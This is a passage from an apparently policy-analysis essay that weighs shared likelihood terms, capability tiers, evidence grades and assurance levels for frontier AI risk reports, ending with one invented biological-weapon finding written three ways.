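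Supporters can also argue that a common scale would let people check developers' judgements over time. Suppose ten developers each make five forecasts a year, such as whether their next model will pass a certain test, and call each outcome "unlikely", defined as a chance of at most 20%. If two of one developer's five "unlikely" outcomes happen, this is weak evidence of poor judgement, because two or more would happen about 26% of the time even if each had a 20% chance. If 20 of all 50 happen, the evidence is much stronger. With independent forecasts and a 20% chance for each outcome, the probability of 20 or more happening is only about one in a thousand.

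Forecasts about AI are not independent, since a sudden advance could prove all ten developers wrong at once, so they would provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. The forecasts also have to be about something people can observe. The EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have reached, and those estimates would be a good place to start.

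But this argument supports numbers more than shared words. If each developer published a probability, outsiders could combine the forecasts even if the developers used different likelihood words.

### The case against

Critics can reply that evaluators don't yet agree on what the tests measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. The United Nations panel adds that models may have memorised the answers to public tests and score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks. If two experts disagree about whether a 70% score shows a dangerous ability, a common tier that starts at 70% doesn't resolve their disagreement.

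This is a strong objection to common capability tiers. It is much weaker against common terms for likelihood and evidence, because an assessor who distrusts the available tests can use those terms to give a wide range and grade the evidence as weak.

A deeper objection is that some harms may have no meaningful probability. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that assigning probabilities normally starts with a list of possible outcomes. For a new drug, doctors know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. For advanced AI, nobody can write the full list, because there are possible harms that nobody has thought of. Probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete.

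Carpenter and colleagues also offer a partial solution. One team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat this regularly, so that more of the possible harms move from unimagined to imagined. In the simplest model, catastrophes happen at random at some average rate, and each causes a random amount of damage. The expected loss is then

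expected loss per year = average number of events per year × average damage per event

If underwriters thought a certain kind of AI-assisted attack would happen once in 50 years and cause $5 billion in damage on average, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. (These figures are invented.) An analyst who used only past events would put the loss at zero, because no such attack has happened.

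The method leaves out harms that nobody has imagined, so its results are best read as minimums. Suppose three catastrophic scenarios, no two of which can happen in the same year, have yearly chances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. If these estimates are right, the chance of some catastrophe is at least 2% a year. An author should write "at least 2%, from the scenarios listed" rather than "2%".

The evidence that underwriters can do this is thin. Carpenter and colleagues build on a US programme that asks insurers about terrorist attacks that have never happened. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, with the date, time and wind conditions specified. But the request they quote asks insurers only how much the attack would cost them. It therefore shows that insurers can estimate the damage from an unprecedented event, which is easier than estimating its probability. Carpenter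 and colleagues support their method with a mathematical model, and they concede that the method can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

The same paper contains a good argument for agreeing on shared terms early. Medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let researchers count drug side effects. Researchers could estimate the rates properly only once doctors recorded the same side effect under the same name. If AI developers and governments wait for good probabilities before they agree on terms, they may never collect the data they need to estimate those probabilities.

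An early standard can also preserve a bad threshold. The field quickly outgrew the 2023 standards for narrow AI, for example, and test scores change even faster. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. A top tier starting at 60% would have been empty in 2023 and would now fail to separate the best models from merely good ones.

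Probability terms don't go out of date the way thresholds do, because a 10% chance means the same for any model. A standards body could give each version of the thresholds an expiry date and have developers report under both the old and new versions during the changeover. It would have to work quickly. When Ressa presented the UN report on 1 July, its figures ran through May, and she said this already felt "like a while ago".

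Finally, a common label can hide disagreement, since experts with quite different estimates can all accept "unlikely". Vague prose hides even more, because anyone who thinks the chance is above zero can agree that something "may" happen.

The remedy in both cases is to publish the disagreement. Before the UN set up its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council be allowed to add dissenting opinions as footnotes to the panel's report. Readers would then know which findings were disputed and why.

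The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also wanted to let the council change the report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change, to encourage political support. This is riskier because delegates have already used the IPCC's official terms to challenge sound statements, and a council that could rewrite the text would have more power than delegates who can only object. Footnotes would let critics record their disagreement without weakening the scientists' conclusion.

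### One finding written three ways

The finding about biological weapons shows what an official would gain from each kind of label. Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that developers "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices". The three versions below apply this finding to a single model. The tier, percentages, evidence grade, assurance level and testing details are invented.

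With only a tier, the finding might read:

> Biology: High.

With a likelihood word and a range, it becomes:

> The model is unlikely (10–30%) to be able to give novices meaningful help in developing a biological weapon.

A version with a likelihood, an evidence grade and an assurance level is much longer:

> The model is unlikely (10–30%) to be able to give novices meaningful help in developing a biological weapon. The evidence is weak because the tests used written questions and no novice worked in a laboratory. Outside testers had three weeks with the unfiltered model and saw little internal information (assurance level 1 of 4).

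An official might think that strong filters are justified if the chance of danger is above 2%, but that delaying the release is justified only if it is above 20%.

| The official's question | Tier only | Likelihood with range | Likelihood, evidence and assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards has the developer promised? | Look them up in its framework | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Are filters worth their cost? | Can't tell | Yes, since even 10% is above 2% | Yes, unless the range itself is badly wrong |
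| Is a delay worth its cost? | Can't tell | Unclear, since 20% is inside the range | Unclear, but a laboratory trial might settle it |
| Could the developer have hidden something? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes, since level 1 testers can't detect intentional deception |

The evidence grade is useful here because the official is undecided about the delay. Suppose a delay does 10 units of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 50. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected harm from release is 0.2 × 50 = 10 units, the same as from a delay. If a trial could first establish for certain whether the model is dangerous, the official would need to delay in only one case out of five, and the average harm would fall to 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. The trial would therefore be worth up to 8 units.

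No real trial would be that conclusive, and the trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range of possible effects. But the official at least knows from the evidence grade and the reason given for it which kind of test is missing. If the report had given the same range and added that novices had already worked with the model in several large trials, another trial would probably be worth much less.

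The assurance level may lead the official to make a different request. A laboratory trial won't reveal whether the developer withheld unfavourable results, so an official who suspects this should ask for an assessment by people who can see the company's internal records.

Even the longest version doesn't include a tier, so the official can't tell from it which safeguards the developer has promised. A developer that adopted this version would still have to print the tier.
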